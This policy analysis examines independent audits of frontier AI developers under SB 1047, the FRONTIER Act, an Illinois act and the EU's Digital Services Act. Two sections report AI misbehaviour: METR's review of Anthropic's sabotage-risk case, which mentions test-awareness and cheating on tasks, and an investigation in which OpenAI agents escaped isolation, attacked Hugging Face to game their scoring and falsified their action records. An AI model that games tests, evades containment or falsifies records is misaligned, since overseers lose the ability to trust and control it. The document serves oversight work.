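A developer's claim that its model poses little catastrophic risk has almost no statistical support. No record of past AI catastrophes exists from which to calculate a rate, and experience with last year's model is a poor guide to a more capable one. Analysts also have no agreed way to turn a test score into a probability of harm. One analyst might assume that 100 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon and that the model raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, which adds a risk of 1 percent a year. Another might assume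 ten people and an increase of 1 in 100,000, which adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Both could defend their assumptions, but their estimates differ a hundredfold.

An outside assessor can still use part of the method by examining how management reached its judgement, including the data and assumptions it used and the evidence it left out. The assessor can then report any weaknesses without vouching for the conclusion. A reader deciding how far to trust the company would learn a lot from this, but a regulator deciding whether to stop a release would want to know how large the risk is.

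### The officer's statement in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have required the senior officer who signed the annual statement of compliance to assess the risk that the model could cause critical harm even if staff followed the safety protocol. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of a model's release.

The statement also had to describe the harms the model might cause and how large they could be, and list the materials and tests the officer relied on. An attorney general could have used that list to see whether a confident statement rested on weak evidence, such as a single slide deck.

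The requirement had the advantage that an executive with full access would have had to assess the risk in writing, rather than just report that everyone had followed the protocol. If a model later caused harm, lawyers could have compared the signed assessment with what the company's researchers were telling each other at the time. But the bill set no method or scale for the assessment, so an executive who wanted to disclose little could have written only that the risk was low. The outside auditor had to check compliance with the section containing this duty, so would have checked that the assessment existed, but probably not whether it was right.

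SB 1047 also offered a way to judge a protocol without measuring risk. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models. The test is practical because frameworks are public and anyone can compare them. It would identify a company that did much less than its rivals, but it wouldn't reveal a problem if every company did too little. The Illinois act contains neither provision.

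### Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This would be in addition to the compliance audit in section 4(c). A developer is very large if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and so avoid the requirement. He would apply it to developers that meet either threshold.

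Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, protections are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This definition can produce strange results. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing 100,000 deaths, and an assessor values each life at $13 million, roughly the figure American transport officials use. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100,000 × $13 million, or $13 billion. If the developer anticipates $50 billion in benefits, the protections would count as acceptable.

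It would also pass even if a $100 million safeguard could cut the risk to 0.1 percent. That safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $11.7 billion, so a sensible regulator would want it. But the definition requires only that total benefits exceed total risk, and they already do. It also allows a more useful model to pose more risk. An assessor could read "adequate" more strictly, and the Under Secretary of Commerce, who would run the system, could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments.

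There is a case for weighing benefits against risks, as drug regulators routinely do, because a rule that tolerated no risk would ban every frontier model. But the patient who takes a drug's risk usually gets its benefit, while most of the people an AI-assisted epidemic would kill might never have used the model.

An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out:

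- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use to judge developers;
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer has carried it out;
- how its methods will keep up with changes in the technology;
- which subcontractors it will use, and the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the assessing.

Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach the acceptable level. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on the decision.

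Once hired, the IVO must report at least every six months on risks from both internal use and released models. It sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven days to say whether that plan is enough. The developer must send the government an account of the whole exchange within 30 days of receiving the report. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

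But the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to make the corrections. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO or give it access, but would apparently owe nothing under section 5 for replying on time with an inadequate plan, unless the Under Secretary's regulations provided otherwise. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, welcomes the bill but wants the government to have tools to push companies to close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Adding those tools would be the most useful amendment to this part of the bill.

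### When an IVO would lose its licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored them. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods.

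Under the Illinois act, an auditor can do its job properly and still pass a developer whose framework is ineffective. Under section 5, the IVO would be accountable for the result. The exception also gives the IVO a reason to report every weakness it finds, because it could lose its licence over one it left out. An IVO might protect itself by listing 60 trivial deficiencies, but the developer could ignore those more easily than it could make up for a missing warning.

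It is hard to establish that a model "failed". The bill sensibly does not require a catastrophe, since waiting for one before revoking a licence would be too late to prevent it. But without a catastrophe, the Under Secretary would have to show that the IVO misjudged the risk by making a better judgement with the same unsettled science. Even a catastrophe would not quite prove a misjudgement, since a 1 in 100,000 risk may be acceptable and the event can still happen. The Under Secretary's best tool is the power to order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate the findings. Similar repeat measurements kept Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, but two honest assessors of AI risk are much more likely to disagree than two honest pollution auditors.

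The bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over any catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed its statutory duties and the government's rules could not be guilty of it. Some protection is probably necessary, because no small research organisation could insure itself against a trillion-dollar claim. But an IVO that was merely careless would risk only its licence. A cap on damages would have given it more reason to be careful.

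### Whether anyone can make the judgement yet

King's main argument for section 5 is flexibility. Congress would not write today's tests into law, where they would soon be out of date, and the licensed assessors would compete to find better ones. The idea goes back to an April 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, who later advised Newsom, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to achieve them. Trahan's office made a similar case for the June discussion draft, which would have required every large developer to have an IVO. The office argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator.

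Competition could also discourage careful assessment. King writes that developers will avoid assessors with a reputation for being slow or expensive, and careful assessors often are both. He expects the threat of losing a licence to prevent shoddy work, which is plausible only if the Under Secretary can recognise such work. The discussion draft would have given licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, and authorised $100 million a year for it, compared with $15 million now. The introduced bill gives licensing to the new Under Secretary instead. King still wants Congress to invest heavily in the centre so that it can supply methods that everyone respects.

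He also compares the two kinds of review to marking essays, where a professor can see at a glance whether the student answered the question but has to work to judge the arguments. Adequacy is the harder question, but a compliance audit takes more than a glance when it involves reading test logs, reconstructing releases and checking whether two colleagues could override the approval system.

The most serious objection to section 5 is that nobody can yet do what it asks. Even Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says that the technology "is hard to measure". An honest Under Secretary might conclude that no applicant's methods were adequate to *ensure* acceptable risk. The duty to hire an IVO would then never begin, because it starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take clients. A less scrupulous Under Secretary would license the best applicants available.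 Those IVOs would then endorse models on evidence they knew to be weak, and the public would reasonably assume from the government licence that the evidence was stronger.

The evidence for judging whether a framework keeps the risk low is poor, but developers already make this judgement every time they release a model, and they earn money by deciding that the risk is acceptable. An independent assessor would have the same evidence but at least lack that motive. It is also easier to show that a safety case is inadequate than that it is adequate. An assessor who cannot put a number on the risk can still point out that testers used only one prompt, or that nobody has tested a safeguard against a determined attacker.

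Congress could keep most of the benefit by requiring an IVO to report only the weaknesses it found, how much each one matters, and whether the developer's conclusion follows from the evidence. METR has already done something close to this for Anthropic. The IVO would certify that the risk is acceptable only once the Commerce Department had recognised a method for measuring it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

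Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 the company argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4.6. It considered eight ways the harm could occur, such as the model hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers an earlier version of the argument, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

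For Opus 4.6, METR received the full report, including five passages that Anthropic redacted for the public. Anthropic also shared a draft review by one of its own teams and answered more than two dozen questions. METR added evidence from its own tests of the model, then rated each of Anthropic's main claims on whether the company had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. An issue counted as "critical" if it would make METR significantly disagree with the overall conclusion.

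METR found no critical issues and agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It fully agreed that five of the eight pathways added little risk and mostly agreed about the other three. Its two major objections were that the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them than it otherwise would, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do by itself.

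The main evidence on those limits was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. At first, three had said this was likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, and doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch new dangerous abilities.

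Another reason for METR's doubt was that it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own long software tasks, compared with five for the previous model. It cautioned that the two sets of runs were not strictly comparable.

The review ends in agreement despite its many criticisms, partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) acknowledges in its summary of the review that it would otherwise have been less confident. Those weeks show that the model is not wildly destructive, but they are weak evidence against slow sabotage, such as corrupted training data, which might do its damage only in a later model. An IVO assessing the model before release would not have had even this evidence.

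The review also does not give a number for "very low". One reader might take it to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and under the FRONTIER Act's definition that difference could decide whether the model was acceptable.

METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR reports that the only change it made for confidentiality was to reword one minor point, and it wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. The veto does not seem to have weakened this review, which is blunt, but readers cannot tell whether a harsher one would have been published.

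Anthropic revised the report in response to the review, and METR's second review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In May, METR (2026) published a similar pair of reviews of another Anthropic argument, about the risk from models that automate AI research.

A compliance audit would have missed most of this. Anthropic had promised to publish a sabotage report and did so. An auditor who asked for the survey records would have seen that five people changed their answers, and could have questioned how Anthropic described the result. But no promise in the framework would have given the auditor grounds to object that surveying 16 colleagues is a weak test of what a model can do.

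### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a different kind of outside review. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

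OpenAI gave the three investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that its AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, most of which had small gaps. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in depth. They could not question the unreleased model that made up about 95 percent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, and they had no direct access to the company's systems.

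The three investigators could not read so much material in six days, so they had AI agents read it and then checked samples by hand. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They made mistakes that took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR discloses all this and says it can't rule out that the AI analysts misled it. To estimate how much was missing from their records, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant message traffic, but that, because of gaps, they had only a little over 90 percent of that traffic.

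OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to break into software and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared service, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents seem to have started the attack to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their instructions and joined in anyway. Some also learned to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications.

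The investigation established a good deal about what the agents did, but it did not judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed in advance to exclude that question, along with the extent of the damage, OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence, and agents' use of similar unauthorised message boards during training since May. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says it noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR admits that its concern not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It would be better if AI companies, like airlines in crash investigations, could not decide which questions investigators may answer.

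According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, would also look for the origin of the behaviour in training and assess whether the planned fixes would work. Six days was enough for a useful account of the facts, but judging OpenAI's remaining risk would have required answers to the two questions left out.

Whether a compliance audit would have caught the problem beforehand depends on what the framework promised. If it promised only to monitor internal use "as appropriate", an auditor could have found nothing wrong. If it promised to isolate agents during dangerous tests, a competent security tester could have listed every service the agents shared and checked whether they could leave each other messages through any of them. The agents used a service that they needed for ordinary work and that its designers had not built to keep users apart.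 An auditor can find this kind of flaw in a control's design before anything goes wrong.

An auditor might also have learned of a warning sign before the attack. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months earlier. But an annual auditor would have had to ask questions in May or June and recognise why the behaviour mattered. The attack lasted about three days, and an auditor who arrived in December would have had to work partly from records that the agents had altered.

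## Writing the audit report and deciding what is published

After reviewing the evidence, the auditor has to choose one of four opinions. Financial auditors have long used the same four, which suit a safety framework with little change. An unmodified opinion has no reservations, and a qualified opinion is favourable except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the auditor concluded that the company did not comply. A disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion.

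The choice depends on what went wrong and whether the problem is "pervasive", the accountants' term for one that affects so much of the accounts, or such an important part, that readers can't rely on the rest. If the furniture maker overvalued the stock in one warehouse and refused to correct the figure, its auditor would give a qualified opinion. The auditor would give an adverse opinion if the company had invented half its customers.

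| | Confined to one part | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material breach | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get important evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

### Model wording for a safety framework

The developer in these examples is invented. An unmodified opinion is due when the auditor has enough evidence and found no material deviation, even if there were minor ones:

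> In our opinion, from 1 January to 31 December 2028 the Company complied, in all material respects, with versions 2.0 and 2.1 of its Frontier AI Framework and the other requirements of Section 10. We did not test the seven commitments in Appendix B because they are too vague. We give no opinion on whether following the Framework keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low.

A qualified opinion is due when a material breach, or a gap in the evidence, affects only one part of the framework:

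> In our opinion, except for the following matter, the Company complied, in all material respects, with its Framework and the other requirements of Section 10 during 2028. From 3 to 17 June the Company did not monitor its employees' use of Model C, although section 5.1 of the Framework requires continuous monitoring. Engineers switched the monitoring off to repair a fault and did not tell the responsible officer.

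An adverse opinion is due when the breaches are pervasive:

> In our opinion, because of the significance of the following matters, the Company did not comply with its Framework during 2028. It released four of its nine models without the safety review that section 4 requires. Staff created the approval records for two of them after release. The Company's controls did not prevent or detect any of these failures.

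The auditor should disclaim when the missing evidence could have changed the whole conclusion, and must still report any breach already found:

> We do not express an opinion on whether the Company complied with its Framework during 2028. The Company did not give us test logs or approval records for the models it used only internally, and we could not get this evidence any other way. Separately, we found that the Company released Model D two days before the model's safety review ended.

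Under the Illinois act, the first two opinions would mean that the developer "substantially complied", the third would mean that it did not, and a disclaimer would leave the question unanswered.

Adverse opinions on the accounts of listed companies are rare, largely because a company can correct a wrong figure before its auditor signs. But a developer that released a model without testing it first can't go back and run the test before the release. Qualified and adverse opinions will therefore probably be more common for safety frameworks than for accounts, and a qualified opinion doesn't necessarily mean scandal.

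### What the Illinois report must contain

The Illinois General Assembly lists the contents of the report but leaves the level of detail to the auditor.

| Required item | What would make it useful |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer substantially complied | One of the four opinions, in plain words |
| Material deviations, with an explanation and rationale | The date, model and promise involved, and whether the evidence supports the company's reason |
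| Recommendations, if applicable | A deadline for each one |
| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including the role of senior personnel | Whether the responsible officer could stop a release, and whether they ever did |
| The people involved in the audit | Who examined what, and which of them came from another firm |
| Conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them | The fee, other business with the developer and recent jobs there |
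| The method and the nature of the information reviewed | How many releases the auditor examined, and what the developer withheld |
| The lead auditor's signature, certifying the results | A statement that it also covers the specialists' work |

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act does not define "internal controls", so the auditor should list the controls examined. The act requires an assessment of these controls but not a separate opinion on them, so the report could open with a clean opinion on compliance and describe weak controls forty pages later. The auditor should put the two findings together on the first page.

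The wording on deviations is also loose. The auditor must describe "material deviations" but explain "any deviation", which could include trivial ones. A short appendix of minor deviations would satisfy either reading, and next year's auditor could use it to see which ones recur.

The list does not expressly require the auditor to state the period covered, the version of the framework, the level of assurance or the promises left untested, but a careful auditor will include all four.

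### Publication and redaction

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. However, nothing prevents a developer from arguing over a draft for months before formally receiving the report. The engagement letter should therefore set a delivery date and require the auditor to keep every draft that management has seen.

The developer writes the summary, which is probably the only part most people will read. The ban on materially misleading statements should deter the developer from leaving out the words "except for". A safer arrangement is for the auditor to write the summary and the developer to publish it unchanged.

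The developer also makes the redactions. It may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. Confidential business information is not one of these grounds, although a developer can restrict how the auditor handles documents to protect it. Nor can the developer lawfully redact a finding just because it is embarrassing. "Public safety" could justify many redactions, though, since almost any description of a weak safeguard might help somebody get past it.

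The published copy must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as possible without revealing the protected information. The auditor can limit the effect of redactions by putting sensitive detail in an appendix rather than in the opinion or the reported deviations. The contract should let the auditor say so publicly if a redaction makes the report misleading.

Few people outside the company will see more than the public does. State officials get the same redacted copy, and DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The attorney general could sue, arguing that an over-redacted report is not a "compliant document", and then ask the court for the original. But the state would have to suspect an improper redaction without being able to read the redacted text. The original should still exist if the state sues,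 because the developer has to keep it for years.

### After a bad report

If an audit opinion is adverse, the Illinois act requires the developer only to publish it. The developer need not follow the recommendations, reply to them or pause a release, and no official has to respond.

The attorney general can seek a fine for the breaches themselves, and the report would be a good starting point for the case. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that the findings may serve as evidence in litigation. The act gives private citizens no right to sue, but it leaves other laws intact, so a customer or shareholder with a claim under those laws could cite the published report. A developer that kept telling the public it followed its framework would also struggle to show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

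An audit report helps only if somebody acts on it. Legislators could, with little added burden, require the developer to publish a reply to each recommendation, saying what it will do and by when. Very large online platforms in Europe already have to do this.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Article 37 requires any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the service meets each of its duties, which range from publishing clear terms of service to assessing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

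The European Commission's audit rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), are much more detailed than those in Illinois. The auditor must give reasonable assurance and reach a conclusion on every duty. Each audit period must begin no later than the day the previous one ended, so a company can't limit the audit to a convenient part of the year. The report includes the contract between company and auditor as an annex. The auditor writes the methods without the company's influence but bases the criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies.

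For each duty, the conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means that the company complied but the auditor suggests an improvement, perhaps to its controls or benchmarks. A qualified conclusion, in the accountants' sense, counts as negative. For example, EY found that Google Shopping had met the duty to summarise its terms "in all material respects, except that" one policy had no proper summary. EY labels such findings "negative – except for" in Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025).

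Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), one negative conclusion makes an audit's overall opinion negative. In the second round of audits, EY examined 352 duties across five Google services and found that Google had met 331 of them, or 94 percent, but all five services received a negative overall opinion. In its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Google objects that this "binary standard" hides each service's real level of compliance. The objection is reasonable because a rule that fails nearly everyone doesn't help readers find the worst offenders. The Illinois phrase "substantially complied" avoids this problem, though it gives the auditor more room to be lenient.

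EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025). The counts below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), in which one of the main auditors assesses its own industry's work. The first-round numbers of services are calculated from percentages in KPMG's analysis.

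| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services: negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Services: positive overall, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| Services: no overall opinion | 2 | 2 |

Each set of percentages for duties adds up to 100, so it excludes duties on which the auditor declined to conclude. The drop in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 percent may therefore result partly from auditors leaving out the hardest cases. Companies had not published all the third-round reports by 1 December 2026, so there are no totals for that round.

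### Why auditors declined to conclude

In the first round of DSA audits, auditors declined to give an opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok met their systemic-risk duties. The European Commission was investigating all four. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025). In the second round, auditors gave no conclusion on the duty to assess systemic risks for 18 percent of services and on the duty to reduce them for 17 percent. Occasionally the reason was simply a lack of evidence, as with the retailer Zalando.

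Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that many auditors in the third round again declined to judge matters under investigation. KPMG gave no assessment of TikTok's protection of minors, and Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the online retailer Shein.

Some auditors decline to give conclusions on matters the Commission is investigating, arguing that it may hold important evidence they have not seen. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong recommended this approach in a position paper. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is reasonable, but the argument about evidence is weak, because every auditor's conclusion rests on the evidence obtained and somebody else may always know more. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that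 permits auditors to leave out these conclusions, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor could give a conclusion on the available evidence and mention the investigation next to it.

FTI Consulting reached conclusions when it audited X in the first round, despite the Commission's open investigation. It was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the systemic-risk duties. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties, arguing that they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision, and hired BDO for the next round. BDO gave no negative conclusion on any duty it judged and declined to judge those under investigation. Its report appeared in late November 2025, and on 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties it had been investigating since 2023.

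A new auditor is not always more lenient. AliExpress, the only other service to change auditors between the first two rounds, had moved from KPMG to FTI by 2026. FTI concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its protections against illegal and unsafe goods were effective enough.

Illinois auditors could soon face the same choice. If California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is still open when OpenAI's first audit report is due, an auditor who followed the European practice would decline to judge OpenAI's promises about containing its agents, the promises readers would most want checked. The engagement letter should bar the auditor from declining to give an opinion solely because an investigation or lawsuit is pending.

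### The follow-up report

Within a month of receiving an auditor's recommendations, a platform must adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out how it will act on each one or justifies not acting on it. The platform must publish this and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report. It may redact the public versions, but must give the Commission and the national regulator the complete text.

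Google's follow-up to its second audit shows how audits can lead to fixes. Google had fixed 11 of the 21 negative findings before the audit ended, and EY had checked those fixes. Nine of the 11 dated from the first audit. Google says it fixed seven more afterwards, which readers must take on trust until the next audit. Some replies are vaguer. When EY found that YouTube had not published 23 policies in two of the EU's 24 official languages, Google answered that it would "assess those policies" and act "to the extent necessary and appropriate". Because that answer is public, people can ask about it a year later.

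### What researchers found wanting

Holznagel mainly criticises the audit criteria. In its Facebook report, EY mostly copied the text of the law as the criterion and added Meta's own definition of any vague term. The contract made Meta responsible for interpretation. For example, Facebook has a duty to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but EY did not raise this, apparently because it had never asked what giving users a real choice would require.

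He also found little sign of ambitious testing, such as sending a platform large numbers of complaints to see how it handles them. On systemic risks, most auditors checked that a risk assessment existed and followed a procedure, without judging whether it was correct. EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", which are the source of many of the risks. Albert adds that the reports describe methods and evidence so vaguely that outsiders can hardly tell what the auditors did.

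The auditors have a partial defence. Under the Commission's rules, they are supposed to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks, and KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic-risk duties to broad, subjective wording that needs more official guidance. But the same rules let an auditor criticise a weak benchmark in a "positive with comments" conclusion, and Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that its definition was inadequate. An auditor can also judge substance, as FTI did in 2026 when it rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

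The reports did reveal some useful facts. Facebook considers a decision on a complaint "timely" if it is made within 72 hours, and it suspends users for "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year.

OpenAI will probably go through a European audit before an Illinois one. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*), and the extra duties begin at the end of December. The first audit would cover roughly 2027. The auditors would examine harms such as illegal content and effects on minors, not whether OpenAI kept the promises in its safety framework.

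### A checklist for readers

Anyone who relies on an audit report can learn most of what matters from six questions, and should ask them before reading the summary.

1. What were the criteria? Look for the version of the framework and for who defined its vague terms. If the company defined them, check whether it did so before the conduct in question.
2. What period does the report cover? X's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers about ten months. Compare the first day with the last day of the previous report, because a model released in a gap between them may have escaped both audits.
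3. What did the auditor exclude? Count the untested promises and check that internal models are in scope. An exclusion may appear only in an appendix or under a heading such as "inherent limitations".
4. What could the auditor not see? A sentence saying that the company cooperated fully is not enough. Find out whether the auditor read full test transcripts or only scores, and whether employees could speak without a company escort.
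5. What deviations did the auditor find? Check whether any of them also appeared last year, whether the explanation is the company's or the auditor's, and who confirmed the repair.
6. Where are the redactions? A missing paragraph about server locations is unremarkable. If the redactions fall in the description of a deviation or the reasons for the opinion, ask the company for a fuller explanation and give the opinion less weight until it provides one.

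## Keeping the opinion valid as new models are released

An audit report covers a past period, and a frontier developer keeps releasing models while the auditor writes it. The opinion remains true of that period, but readers are mistaken if they take it to describe the models they are using now.

The audit criteria themselves can change quickly. An auditor who examined Anthropic's conduct in 2025 and signed the opinion in March 2026 would have measured the company partly against a commitment it had dropped the month before.

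The timeline below adds model releases. The hypothetical developer releases a model every two months, keeps each one on sale for a year and revises its framework three times a year. The audit covered 2028.

| Date in 2029 | Event | Models the audit missed | Framework versions the audit missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Model G released | 1 | 0 |
| 10 February | Framework 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 March | Model H released | 2 | 1 |
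| 31 March (three months) | Auditor delivers the report | 2 | 1 |
| 30 April | Developer publishes the report | 2 | 1 |
| 15 May | Model I released | 3 | 1 |
| 20 June | Framework 3.1 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 June (six months) | | 3 | 2 |
| 15 July | Model J released | 4 | 2 |
| 15 September | Model K released | 5 | 2 |
| 5 October | Framework 3.2 | 5 | 3 |
| 15 November | Model L released | 6 | 3 |
| 31 December (twelve months) | | 6 | 3 |

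The report is already out of date when it is published. By the end of the year, customers can use six models, none of which the auditor has examined. If the next report takes as long, it will appear in April 2030, 16 months after the end of the period the old one covers. A breach on a random day in the year also takes an average of ten months to become public, six until the period ends and four until the report is published.

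### Opinions on a date and opinions on a period

An auditor can give an opinion on a single date or on a period. For software that blocks the release of any model without a recorded approval, an opinion as of 31 December 2028 would mean that the block was in place and well designed on that day. An opinion on all of 2028 would mean that the block also worked on every release that year. Security auditors sell both kinds, as "Type 1" and "Type 2" reports. Customers usually prefer Type 2, which typically covers three to twelve months.

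An opinion that covers a system as of a single date is quick to produce but can become outdated almost immediately. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

A short period, however, gives the auditor less to test. By the sampling formula for controls, two clean releases in a quarter rule out only failure rates above 78 percent, while six in a year rule out rates above 39 percent. Both results are weak evidence, but the auditor can pool the quarters as long as the control has not changed.

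Whichever kind the auditor chooses, the dates belong at the top of the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. The dates let a reader see immediately that these did not include a model finished in April.

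### What the first Illinois auditors will have to test

An auditor hired in the first week of January 2028, when the Illinois framework and audit duties both start, could read the framework and examine the design of the controls, but would have only a few days of the company's conduct to check against its promises. Even an audit covering all of January might not include a model release.

The Illinois General Assembly set no separate start date for transparency reports or for the ban on misleading statements, so those duties seem to apply from January 2027, when the act takes effect. An auditor working in early 2028 could test a year of compliance with both.

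The wording of the audit clause is a longer-lasting problem. The clause sets no deadline for the report and doesn't specify what period the audit must cover. It only requires a developer to "annually retain", or hire, an auditor. Under a literal reading, a developer could hire an auditor in January 2028 for an opinion covering a single day and hire the next one in December 2029. It would have retained an auditor in each calendar year, but almost two years of its conduct would have gone unexamined. A court might well reject that reading, but the developer could argue for it. The federal bill's compliance audit has the same gap, although the U.S. House of Representatives text requires licensed assessors to state the period their reports cover.

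Legislators could fix this by requiring each audit to cover the 12 months after the last audit period and the auditor to report within 90 days. Until they do, the engagement letter should set the dates. A sensible first period is January to June 2028, with a report by September, followed by full years. Developers could also pay for a trial audit of 2027 against the framework they already publish in California, to find out which records they are failing to keep.

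### Covering the months between reports

Auditors in other fields have several ways to keep an opinion current. The costs below are rough guesses for the invented developer, assuming one auditor costs $6,000 a week. The last row assumes a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic. For comparison, a moderate-assurance audit of the whole company would cost about $1 million.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main weakness |
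|---|---|---|
| Quarterly interim reviews | $108,000 a year for three | The reviewer mostly asks questions and tests little |
| Gap letters signed by management | Almost nothing | No outsider checks them |
| A review after each release or framework change | $216,000 a year for nine | The developer may decide what counts as a change |
| A check before each release | $72,000 a year for six, plus any delay to launches | The auditor becomes part of the process it audits |
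| Continuous monitoring of controls | $150,000 to build, then less | It catches only what the logs record |
| Evaluators inside the company | $1.8 million a year | The company can usually end the arrangement |

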